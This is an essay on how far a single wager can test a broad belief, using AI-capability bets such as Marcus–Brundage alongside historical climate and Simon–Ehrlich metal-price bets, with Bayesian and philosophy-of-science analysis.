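# When a single bet can and cannot test a broad view about AI risk

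## What a bet reveals about the beliefs behind it

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet they made on 30 December 2024 about whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage, a policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI, will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

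The two men describe the bet as "a trackable test" of views that Brundage had already stated. Such bets have become a common way to argue about AI in public. Each replaces a large disagreement with a small one that a judge can settle on a set date. What can we conclude about the large disagreement from the result?

The large disagreement is between broad views, or worldviews, which are connected sets of beliefs about how a part of the world works. One example is the view that advanced AI will probably escape human control. Someone who holds it usually has beliefs about how fast the technology will improve, how well engineers can shape a system's goals, how companies behave in a race and how governments respond, and no single event provides evidence about all of these.

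"AI risk" is a loose term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. Malfunctions include loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. When people argue about whether AI is dangerous, they mostly have in mind malicious use, loss of control, and human extinction, the worst outcome that could follow from either.

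Most AI bets are about what AI can do or how it affects the economy, because those are easier to check than how dangerous it is. Capability, economic effect and danger are separate questions, though. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between them: a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or its risk in the real world. A system could do well on every test and still have little economic effect, and even a large economic effect would not show that it was dangerous. Marcus and Brundage, for example, take opposite sides on capability but share some of the same worry, which neither would have to give up if he lost. Brundage expects very rapid progress by default and thinks there should be "brakes", while Marcus worries about rapid progress that outruns work on aligning AI with human values.

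### Stakes, odds and the break-even probability

A bet needs two stakes (what each side gives up if it loses), a deadline, a judge, and a resolution rule (the written terms that decide who wins). The ratio of the stakes gives the odds, so stakes of $20,000 against $2,000 mean odds of 10 to 1.

The stakes of a bet determine its break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bettor neither gains nor loses on average. If a bettor risks L to win W and has a chance p of winning, the average gain is pW − (1 − p)L, which is zero when p = L/(L + W). Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs a 10/11 chance of winning, about 91%, to break even. Marcus, on the other side, needs only a 1/11 chance that AI falls short.

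This number often sets only a very loose limit on what a bettor believes. If Brundage was betting to make money, he thought AI had at least a 91% chance of doing the tasks. Marcus could have put that chance at 85% and still expected to profit. The published terms include a note advising readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Early on, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also favored Marcus's side, giving Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average.

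The idea that a bet can measure a belief exactly goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked on the foundations of probability in the early twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains their idea, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who would either buy or sell a $1 ticket at 91 cents believes the event to degree 0.91. But real bettors take only one side, at a price they like, so their bets don't reveal the price at which they would take either side.

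Bets can fail to reveal beliefs for other reasons. People may bet to misrepresent their opinion, or refuse to bet at all. A thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The prize may be worthless if the bet is won. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. Betting can also change the probability of the event, as when a large bet on sleeping well keeps the bettor awake. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* generalizes this last worry into the objection that how likely I think something is can differ from how likely I think it would be if I bet on it.

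The bet between Marcus and Brundage calls for caution for a simpler reason. Both have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity. They say the purpose is to contribute to public discussion, which seems right, but the pledge means that losing would cost Brundage a good deal less than the $20,000 figure suggests. He might therefore accept odds that he would refuse if he stood to lose his own money.

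### From a broad view to a resolution rule

No judge could rule on a bet that "AI will transform mathematics" because the claim is so vague that both sides would say they had won. A bet needs a measurable event that a judge can check on a set date, and replacing the claim with such an event is called operationalization.

The word comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations scientists use to measure it. Bridgman thought that surveyors, who measure the length of a field with a rod, and astronomers, who infer the distance to a star from light, are in principle using two concepts that share a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers now regard this as too extreme for a theory of meaning. Einstein told Bridgman that a physical theory did not need an operational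 test for each of its assertions. The doctrine is still a useful warning to bettors that changing how they measure something may change what they are betting on.

Part of a broad view can be lost when bettors turn it into a prediction, when they choose a measurable proxy for that prediction, or when they word the rule for settling the bet.

Someone can win a bet even if the broader claim it was meant to test is false. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, a paper at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt put up $750 against $250, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning to justify the odds. He conceded in August 2026, when no AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, because he had come to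 expect one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he says he was wrong to expect slower progress. He had also imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He says this is "definitely not true", because the high-quality work that models do is still a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do. The bet used one paper to test something like "AI can do what a good mathematician does", but Besiroglu could win without that larger claim being true.

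Choosing a proxy for a prediction is hard in a different way. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) had to define a crash. They chose three revenue thresholds, one each for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, and agreed that meeting two of them would count. They admit that good criteria were hard to find. Under theirs, a collapse in share prices that left revenue intact would not count as a crash, though many investors would call it one. The forecasting company Good Judgment calls this problem the rigor-relevance trade-off. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* gives the example of a manager who wants to know about "market conditions" and gets a question about the average US tariff on Chinese imports on a particular day. That question has a clear answer, but it may not help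 the manager much.

A proxy can also come to depend on something that neither side cares about. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who write AI forecasting questions, gives the example of a question about when a program with no hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. So few people were working on the problem that the answer depended on whether anyone with money and skill would take it up, even though it sounds like a question about machine reasoning.

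A bet's result can also depend on its wording. The same guide gives the example of a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the US government takes over Ford to rescue its car business, and Ford happens to have a self-driving research division, the answer is technically yes. Even friendly bettors can come to describe the same bet differently. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, wrote that the AI had to match the number theory papers that the *Annals* publishes, with no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. A year later, in a summary that *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces, Litt set the bar at "the best few papers published in 2025", at a cost comparable to that of human experts. That is a higher bar, and the difference could have mattered if Litt, who was also the judge,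 had wanted to fight over it.

Bettors can guard against some of this by relying more on the judge and less on the bet's wording. Marcus and Brundage gave their panel broad discretion and told it to ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. This deals with the Angry Birds problem, but the winner now depends on the panel's opinion about something that may never have happened, and the bet was meant to replace opinions of that sort.

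### How much one result can count

Suppose nothing has gone missing and the event is a fair test. How far should the result move a bystander? The measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability the rival view gave to it. Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form, which the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Bayes’ rule* gives as follows:

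odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

Suppose an event has a 60% chance under one view and a 30% chance under a rival view, and it happens. The ratio of those chances is 2, so a bystander who had thought the two views equally likely should now favor the first by 2 to 1, or about 67% to 33%. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 40/70, and the bystander's probability for the first view should have dropped to about 36%.

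Arbital's *Bayes' rule* measures evidence in bits. One bit doubles the odds, and bits from independent results add up, so two one-bit results take the bystander from even odds to 4 to 1. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against a view would need between six and seven bits to reach even odds. This is why one lost bet seldom converts anyone, and why a person who keeps their view after losing isn't necessarily being stubborn.

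Now let both views expect the event, one at 95% and the other at 90%. It happens, and the ratio is 1.06, less than a tenth of a bit. The result has tested nothing, whoever collects the money. (Had the event failed, the ratio would have been 5/10, a full bit against the more confident view, so how much a question can be expected to teach is a separate calculation from how much its answer did teach.)

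The size of the stakes doesn't affect how much a bystander learns from a bet. Imagine two people who nearly agree, putting the chance of AI doing eight of the ten tasks at 92% and 90%. The break-even point on the Marcus–Brundage terms is 91%, so each can take a side and expect a profit. If AI does the tasks, the person at 90% pays $2,000 and the bystander gains about 0.03 bits of evidence. If AI falls short, the person at 92% pays $20,000 and the bystander gains about a third of a bit.

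### The event, the forecaster and the view

A resolved bet can help show who was right about the event, who forecasts well, and whose broad view is true. People easily confuse these questions, but each needs different evidence.

The judge's ruling settles who was right about the event. Even a sound forecaster sometimes loses. Someone who correctly gives events a 91% chance should still be wrong about one time in eleven.

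You need many questions to find out who forecasts well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues used tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to look for unusually accurate people, whom they called superforecasters. They scored entrants with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that, across more than 400 questions over four years, Tetlock's programme had average scores 25% to 70% lower than its rivals, including a prediction market of analysts with classified information. But the organisers picked questions that would resolve soon and to which experts gave probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues expect the power of their methods to "fall toward zero" for rarer events, and they add that nobody knows where the benefit runs out.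 So a good record on elections and bond yields is weak support for someone's estimate of the probability of human extinction.

It may be weak support on AI progress too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss at 5% proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that skill on ordinary questions does not yet carry over to AI progress.

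It is harder still to tell from a bet whether a broad view is true, because a view has to give the event a probability before anyone can compute a likelihood ratio, and broad views rarely include numbers. They consist largely of claims about causes, such as that competition will make companies careless or that training will give systems aims their makers did not intend. Alexander points out that a prediction market can pay out only on events that people can observe, and the same is true of a private bet. To get from a cause to an observable event, a bettor has to add further beliefs about timing, money and other people's behaviour. When the prediction fails, any of those beliefs could be the mistaken one, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

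## Why a failed prediction does not say which belief was wrong

Suppose someone thinks that training gives AI systems aims their makers did not intend, and therefore bets that a regulator will order a company to withdraw an AI system within two years. Two years pass without such an order. The view may be wrong, or the unintended aims may never have shown up in behaviour, or nobody may have noticed them, or the regulator may have lacked the power or will to act.

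Call the broad view H, the further beliefs behind the prediction A (philosophers call them auxiliary assumptions), and the predicted event E. If H and A together imply E, and E does not happen, then at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone does not show which. A usually stands for many beliefs, so the loser of a bet can blame one of them instead of H.

### Duhem on light and Quine on everything

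The argument comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). One of his examples is an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is. Newton had held that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles, and that materials attract or repel the projectiles passing through them. With further assumptions about those forces, this implies that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light is a wave in a medium called the ether, implies that it travels more slowly in water. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror and found that light was slower in water. His apparatus produced two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish, and their order from left to right showed which speed was greater.

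François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory. Duhem disagreed, because the result contradicted the whole system from which Newton's followers had derived the speeds, and the error could lie in their assumptions about the forces. He thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had tried. The result didn't prove the wave theory either, since there may always be a third possibility nobody has thought of. James Clerk Maxwell later supplied one by describing light as an electrical disturbance.

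Duhem concluded that no physics experiment can conclusively decide between two hypotheses. The philosopher Alejandro Cassini (2015) defends a more modest role for such "crucial" experiments, arguing against Duhem that they can confirm one theory and disconfirm its rivals without giving anyone sufficient reason to accept or reject them. It is sensible to hold bets to the same standard.

Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Logic alone can't show which assumption is wrong, so Duhem left the choice to what he called good sense. Jean-Baptiste Biot had spent years defending the theory that light is made of projectiles, adding one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He could have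 kept defending it without contradicting himself, but Duhem thought that would have been unreasonable.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) made a much wider claim than Duhem's. Duhem was writing about physics, and he thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb still moves has a logically simpler test. Quine included everything we believe, even mathematics and logic. He thought that we can test our beliefs against experience only together, "as a corporate body", a phrase that Gershman (2019) quotes in a study of how people protect their theories. He rejected the dogma that each meaningful statement can be translated into statements about immediate experience, which would give every belief its own set of observations to confirm or refute it. He held that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we make drastic enough changes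 to our other beliefs.

This is of limited use to a bettor. Someone could save a belief by giving up arithmetic, but that doesn't make it reasonable to do so. In the anthology that reprints Duhem's chapter, the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that claims of this kind are either true but innocuous or dramatic and false. For bets, Duhem's narrower point is enough. Logic doesn't settle which belief was wrong, and some choices are more reasonable than others, though it is hard to say which.

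### Popper, Lakatos and Mayo

Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, but he saw that a theorist can avoid any refutation by adding an auxiliary assumption. He therefore proposed accepting such an assumption only if it leaves the theory at least as testable as before.

Popper's rule can identify which excuses are worth testing, but not which are true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, he proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and this time the fault lay in Newton's laws, which Einstein replaced. The rule allows both proposals because astronomers could look for both planets,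 but they had to look to learn which one existed. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), a defence of Popper's approach, argues that scientists should also measure how well each auxiliary assumption has itself stood up to tests.

Imre Lakatos thought it normal for scientists to protect a theory when a prediction fails. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change instead. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away results after the fact.

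One of his examples is William Prout's idea, from 1815, that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of the weight of a hydrogen atom. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit. A century later chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes whose weights are close to whole multiples. They had been wrong to assume that a chemically pure sample contains only one kind of atom.

As Lakatos describes, people who argue about AI risk often respond to losing a bet about timing by changing the date and keeping their core belief. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit on this, and so could never tell the losing side to stop. Prout's followers waited a century, but I doubt that anyone betting on AI would wait that long.

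In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Deborah Mayo points out that scientists regularly tackle problems like Duhem's and often solve them by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Her standard is a severe test, one that a claim would very probably fail if it were false. For example, astronomers photographed the 1919 eclipse to find out whether the Sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted. One telescope in Brazil gave a figure close to the Newtonian one. The astronomers blamed the Sun's heat, which they thought had distorted a mirror. They had some evidence for this besides the figure itself, because the star images on that telescope's plates were out of focus.

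Nobody can run 2027 again with more money or looser regulation, so a bet on a single date gives people fewer chances to test their assumptions than a repeatable experiment would. They can still check some assumptions afterwards. If the loser says AI could have done a task but nobody tried, others can find out whether anybody did.

### The blame in numbers

A Bayesian treats H and A as two uncertain claims and works out how much the failed prediction should lower confidence in each. Jon Dorling proposed this approach in 1979, in the earliest Bayesian treatment that Sober (2004) lists.

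Suppose that H, the broad view, and A, the auxiliary assumption, are independent, and that E is certain if both are true and has a 50% chance of failing otherwise. A bettor gives H a probability of 0.80 and A a probability of 0.50, and then E fails.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that E fails | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
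| H true, A false | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| H false, A true | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| H false, A false | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.30, gives the last column. The probability of the broad view drops only from 0.80 to 0.67, while that of the auxiliary assumption, which was less probable to begin with, drops from 0.50 to 0.17.

If the bettor had instead given the view a probability of 0.50 and the auxiliary assumption 0.90, the same failure would lower the view to 0.09 and the assumption only to 0.82. The failure counts mostly against the view because the bettor was already confident in the assumption.

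The reason is easiest to see from the likelihood ratio. If H is false, E fails half the time. If H is true, E can fail only when A is false, and then it fails half the time. So the ratio is simply the probability that A is false. When A has a probability of 0.90, the ratio is 0.1, more than three bits of evidence against the view. At 0.50 it is one bit. A bettor who relies on three independent assumptions, each 80% likely, has only a 51% chance that all of them hold, so even three fairly safe assumptions leave the failure worth about one bit. (If E happens, the ratio is 1 plus the probability of A. It can never exceed 2, so on these numbers a win is worth at most one bit.)

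So two people can agree about the view, see the same result and reasonably disagree afterwards. Suppose both give the view a probability of 0.80 before the result. One gives the auxiliary assumption, A, a probability of 0.50 and ends up with 0.67 for the view. The other gives A 0.90 and ends up with 0.29 for the view. Both calculations are correct, and re-examining the result won't resolve the disagreement, because it comes from their different probabilities for A.

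Several lost bets are stronger evidence against a view than one, but only if they depend on different assumptions. With the same numbers, five losses that depend on five independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.50, would lower the probability of the view from 0.80 to about 0.11. If all five bets depend on the same assumption, the first loss rules out the case in which the view and the assumption are both true. The other four losses are equally likely in all the remaining cases, so they add no evidence. If someone loses five bets because AI progress was slower than expected, the five losses together may be no more evidence against the rest of the view than one loss would be.

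Philosophers dispute whether this kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem. Michael Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that Dorling's solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the part of the change that comes only from learning that H and A are not both true. In the example above the two methods agree, because E is equally likely to fail in each remaining case. They give different results if the rival view predicted the failure. Suppose E has a 90% chance of failing whenever H is false, and everything else is as in the table. H then falls to 0.53 under Dorling's method and 0.67 under Strevens's. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two methods, favors Dorling's. That seems right for a bet, because the person on the other side usually did predict the failure and should get credit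 for it.

Mayo thinks the whole Bayesian approach fails, and asks in her subtitle what belief has to do with it. This is a serious worry for bets, because losers who can choose the probability of A after seeing the result can choose one that saves their view. The numbers above constrain only people who wrote them down before the result. A bet therefore tests a broad view only as far as the linking assumptions were secure and both sides had agreed on them beforehand.

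### How experts explain a miss

Philip Tetlock studied experts who wrote down their probabilities before the outcome was known. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he followed experts to see whether the events they had forecast happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) treats such forecasts as "reputational bets". Each expert gave the probability that their own view of the underlying forces was correct, the probability of an outcome if it was, and the probability of that outcome if the main rival view was correct. Those three numbers determine how much the expert should change their confidence in their view. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a view, and gives an outcome a 20% chance if that view is correct and a 60% chance if the rival view is. If the outcome occurs, their confidence in their view should drop to 57%.

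The experts whose predictions failed changed their beliefs much less than they should have, given the probabilities they had stated. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who hold a strong broad view and explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. After an unexpected outcome, foxes changed their beliefs roughly three-fifths as much as they should have, and hedgehogs roughly one-fifth.

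Some experts said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, as when a country announced market reforms but did not carry them out. Some blamed an outside shock. Others said that they had almost been right, which Tetlock calls the close-call defence. For example, an expert who had expected communist hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could say that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Experts also said that only their timing was wrong, that politics is too unpredictable for a miss to mean much, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Some said they had made the right mistake, since it is better to overestimate a threat than to underestimate it.

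Any of these defences could be true, and coups do sometimes fail narrowly. But the defences are suspicious because experts used them selectively. In experiments that Tetlock published in 1998, experts welcomed the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it helped excuse their own failed forecasts, and resisted it when it cast doubt on their explanations of the past.

Anyone who loses a bet about AI can claim to have been "just off on timing", because every bet has a deadline. This is a fair defence of the view that AI will eventually be dangerous, but not of the view that AI will be dangerous soon, because then the timing was part of the hypothesis.

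### The bet between Hansen and Ellsaesser

In 1990 James Hansen, the head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, offered to bet that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. Two years earlier he had told the US Senate that he was 99% confident the warming trend was real. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist who doubted the danger, accepted for $100. According to Meadows (1991), Hansen agreed to a demanding definition, under which the year had to set temperature records for the land, the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere. The year 1990 set all three records, and Ellsaesser paid. "I think he lucked out," he said. "It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on." Paul Ehrlich also kept his view after losing a bet on metal prices a few months earlier.

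Ellsaesser had lost a bet on something that was mostly noise, so he was not necessarily being stubborn. Hansen writes in *1988* (2021) that he expected warming of almost 0.2°C per decade, and that a single year's temperature typically differs from its 30-year average by 0.13°C. Three years of warming at that rate would add about 0.06°C, less than half of a typical fluctuation.

The economist Gilbert Bassett, in *Breaking Recent Global Temperature Records*, calculated how likely a new record was in the three years after the record of 1988. The answer depended heavily on the model:

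| Assumption about global temperature | Chance of a record within three years |
|---|---|
| No trend, each year independent of the last | 6% |
| Upward trend, each year independent | 37% |
| No trend, each year tends to resemble the last | 65% |
| Upward trend, each year tends to resemble the last | 75% |

If the alternative to warming was a climate without a trend in which years are independent, the record was about 12 times as likely on Hansen's view, and Ellsaesser should have been shaken. If the alternative was a climate without a trend in which warm years follow warm years, the ratio was 75/65, or about 1.15, which is a fifth of a bit. The auxiliary assumption about how one year affects the next made nearly all the difference. (Bassett used surface temperatures for 1989 to 1991, and the actual bet required three measures to agree, so his figures are only a rough guide to it.)

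A sceptic with the right model of the climate could lose this bet and hardly change his mind. But he would be wrong to blame luck, because on that model a record was more likely than not, and he should have refused to bet at even money.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 happened to provide a better test. It cooled the planet, and temperatures in 1992 were well below the recent peak. Hansen and Wilson (1993), in *Commentary on the Significance of Global Temperature Records*, noted that if temperature changes were only statistical fluctuations, the odds were now against a new record for the rest of the decade. Climate models with rising greenhouse gases suggested that new records were likely. A new record had been set by 1998, though a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, contributed. The original question, almost unchanged, had become a good test because the two sides now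 gave different answers.

The climate scientist James Annan bet £100 against the sceptic David Whitehouse that HadCRUT, a British temperature series, would show a new record by 2011. Annan lost, although Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, reports that he had put his chance of winning at 87.5%. A reader commenting on *Don't climate bet against the house*, a 2021 post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, wrote that 1998 was 0.55°C above the baseline and 2010 only 0.48°C, and that Annan would have won with another temperature series. Hansen and Wilson had warned in 1993 that series would differ in this way, and that the ranking of two years is uncertain when they are less than about 0.1°C apart.

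Annan also kept his view, and he was right to. He could blame the choice of series, and anyone could check this against the others. He had also made a prediction that depended less on single years. In 2005 he bet two Russian scientists $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003, and he won easily.

The loser of a bet can reasonably blame a particular assumption rather than the broad view if that assumption was stated before the result and other people can check whether it was false without looking at who won. The revised view should also predict something that could turn out to be wrong. A bettor who really thinks the opponent was lucky ought to be glad to bet again. A bettor who would have treated a win as proof of the whole outlook also can't dismiss a loss as noise.

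Hansen has continued to make predictions of this kind, and now explains more of his reasoning. In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (June 2026) wrote that a near-term projection is most useful when its physical basis is clear, and they explained theirs. They think that the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases and that, between 1970 and 2005, growing pollution from aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight) hid some of the warming. If the year turned out cool, that could still be noise, but a critic would know which two beliefs to examine first.

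## The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices, 1980 to 1990

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich thought that a growing population would soon exhaust the resources it depended on, and he kept this view after losing the bet on metal prices. His bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1974 he wrote that mankind would enter "a genuine age of scarcity" before 1985.

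The economist Julian Simon had worried about population growth too. According to his biography at Econlib, an economics website, he changed his mind after reading *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), which showed that the cost of producing a unit of minerals had fallen steeply between 1890 and 1957. Simon came to think that people respond to shortages in ways that end them. When a metal becomes expensive, they use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. He expected prices to spike from time to time, but eventually to fall below their level before the spike.

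Simon could have been right about resources and still lost a ten-year bet. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports that he always admitted this.

### The terms and the cheque

In 1969 Ehrlich had said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon complained that Ehrlich never suffered for being wrong. In *Social Science Quarterly*, he offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments would "not rise in the long run". His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose a ten-year period and five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon then cut the sum to $1,000, saying the principle mattered more than the amount.

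The bettors worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy in September 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. A clause would cancel the bet if the United States was at war when it ended.

Because the payment depended on how far prices moved, the stakes don't imply a break-even probability. Agreeing to the terms showed only that Ehrlich expected the basket to become more expensive on average and Simon expected it to become cheaper, not how fast either expected prices to change.

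All five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. The second column below gives Econlib's figures. The third converts them to ordinary dollar prices, using the about 58% rise in US consumer prices over the decade.

| Metal | Change after inflation | Change in dollar price |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | −18% | +30% |
| Chromium | −40% | −5% |
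| Nickel | −3% | +53% |
| Tin | −72% | −56% |
| Tungsten | −57% | −32% |
| Average | −38% | −2% |

Accounts of the bet disagree on how far the basket fell. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the real fall at 36%. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), writes that the $1,000 basket had dropped by $576, which would be 57.6%. The figures differ because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. By then it took about $1,580 to buy what $1,000 had bought in 1980, and the metals were worth about $1,004. The gap is $576, which is 36% of $1,580. (The 38% in the table is close to this, and the small difference probably comes from rounding and from different price records.)

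Without adjusting for inflation, the basket of metals was worth almost exactly the same at the end of the bet as at the beginning. Simon won because nearly everything else had become more expensive.

Accounts also disagree on how many metals fell in dollar price, but only three of the five did. With inflation of 58%, a metal had to lose more than 37% of its real value before its dollar price fell, and copper and nickel lost much less than that. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) both say that all five fell. Reason's *Resource Bet Redux* says that all five dropped by more than half, but only tin and tungsten did, and tungsten's drop was that large only after adjusting for inflation.

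The result for some metals was close. Using average prices for each year, Ritchie finds that chromium was only slightly cheaper in 1990 than in 1980. If the bet had ended in 1989, both chromium and nickel would have been more expensive than at the start.

### Rerunning the bet in other decades

Several researchers have asked whether Simon or Ehrlich would have won the same bet at other times. They use more than a century of prices, mostly from the US Geological Survey, and reach different conclusions. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) also analyses the bet, using financial economics.

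| Analysis | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket after inflation, 99 ten-year windows, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket after inflation, 84 windows of 25 years | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated repeats of the bet | Ehrlich wins 63% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Basket in hours of work, 110 ten-year windows, 1900–2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
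| Pooley and Tupy | The same, leaving out war years (73 windows) | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Ritchie | Each metal separately after inflation, decade by decade since 1900 | About even |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, since 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst ten-year periods for the basket in their data. They think using the bet to argue against environmental regulation is wholly inappropriate.

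They are right that one decade proves little, but their own percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 99 windows overlap heavily. A bet from 1980 to 1990 and one from 1981 to 1991, for example, share nine years of prices. The whole period contains only ten separate decades and four separate windows of 25 years. If each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would have a 38% chance of winning at least six of the ten.

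Kiel and colleagues also calculate that Ehrlich would have made an average profit of 12.8% on a ten-year bet. Prices with no trend can produce an average profit too, so this figure doesn't show that metals are getting scarcer. If a metal doubles in price in one decade and halves in the next, it ends where it started, but its average return per decade is 25%.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Ritchie, who treats each metal as a separate bet, finds an even split. If tin doubles and copper halves, each man wins one of her bets. In the original basket, though, $200 of tin becomes $400 and $200 of copper becomes $100, so the two together rise from $400 to $500 and Ehrlich wins. When metal prices fluctuate without a trend, the original terms give Ehrlich a modest advantage.

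Emmett and Grabowski treat the bet as a financial contract in which Ehrlich held the metals and Simon had sold them short, so Simon would profit if their prices fell. They ask what each man should have done with the information he had in 1980. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), a blog post that quotes their findings, reports that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible. He was betting on a general trend, and a broad basket follows it more closely than five metals do. Simon let Ehrlich choose the metals, and so took a larger risk than his theory required.

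Ehrlich could also have chosen a better basket of metals. A broader one would still have lost, though perhaps by a few hundred dollars less. He would also have done better with the mix that offered the highest expected return for the risk he was taking. A basket of the metals that moved most strongly with the market would have suited his confidence in rising prices, but it would have failed. In the simulation, which repeats the bet many times with artificial price histories, Simon wins only 37% of the time.

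Pooley and Tupy, whose article also appears on the website Human Progress, reach the opposite verdict mainly because they use a different measure. They divide the price of each metal by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers, which gives the hours of work needed to buy it. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold. US consumer prices rose by about the same factor, so the metals kept pace with other goods. Hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so buying the same metals took 87% fewer hours of work.

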